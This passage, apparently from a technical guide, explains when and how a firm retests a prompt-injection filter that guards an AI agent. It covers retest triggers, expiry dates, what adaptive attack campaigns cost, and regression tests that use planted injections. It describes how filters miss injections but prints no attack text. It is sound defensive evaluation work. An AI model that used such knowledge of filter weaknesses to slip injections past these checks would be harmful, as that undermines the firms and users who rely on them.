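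Reviewers' accuracy is also hard to measure with small samples. In an example from Jarmak, 2% of items are defective, so 100 random items contain only two defects. A reviewer who overlooks one of them appears to catch 50% instead of 100%.

### When to run a new acceptance test

The firm should decide before deployment which events will cancel the old result.

| Event | What the firm has to test again |
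|---|---|
| New model, prompt, rules or threshold in the filter | Everything, including clean documents |
| New agent model or agent program | Attack success and adaptive campaigns, and the miss rate if the filter now receives text in a different form |
| New tool, language or type of document | Planted injections and clean documents of that kind |
| Published attack on the filter, or a miss in service | New injections and campaigns that use the same method |
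| Alarm from the live test injections | First whether the filter is running, then everything |

This list works only for events the firm hears about. The firm could try to detect other changes automatically by measuring how different new documents look from those in the test. Biswas tried something similar with attacks. A classifier could tell each new set of attacks from the direct injections almost perfectly, even the jailbreaks, which the detectors handled well. A measure like this would raise an alarm at almost any change, whether or not the filter could cope with it.

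An expiry date limits how long a firm can rely on a test result after changes that nobody notices, though it doesn't detect those changes. Suppose that each month another 1% of real injections are of a kind that the test didn't include. By the formula for new kinds of injection, the limit on the filter's miss rate rises from 1% to about 5% after four months. A firm that tolerates 5% should then let the result expire. The monthly 1% is a guess until the firm has tested the filter on injections collected since the last test.

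### What retesting costs

Running the tests is the cheap part of the work. Nguyen and colleagues spent about $130 on commercial models for roughly 18,000 attacked runs, mostly with small models, which is less than a cent per run. Larger models and longer tasks cost more. The median spending limit in INFUSE was $1.50 per run. If each attempt cost that much, the 16,000 attempts in 20 adaptive campaigns would cost $24,000.

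Writing new injections takes far more work. If the vendor updates the filter every month, a firm using the plan with 628 injections needs 7,536 new ones a year. At 20 minutes each to write and check, they take about 2,500 hours, more than a full-time job. Frequent testing also rejects more good filters. A filter with 99.9% recall passes a single test 97% of the time, but passes all twelve in a year only 73% of the time.

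A regression test takes much less work. The firm keeps the injections from earlier tests and runs the old and new versions of the filter on the same documents. Any injection that the old version removed but the new one misses is a warning. People need to read only the outputs that differ.

A regression test with 628 unrelated injections will almost certainly detect an update that makes the filter miss 1% of the injections it used to catch, but has only a 47% chance of detecting one that makes it miss 0.1%. Passing the test also can't renew the original bound, because the vendor may have used the old injections to improve the filter, and the update may have introduced a weakness that none of them would reveal.

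A firm that can't afford a full test for every update can run the regression test each time and keep the full test for major changes and the expiry date. It should compare every update with the version that passed the acceptance test, because a series of small losses could go unnoticed if it compared each update only with the previous version.
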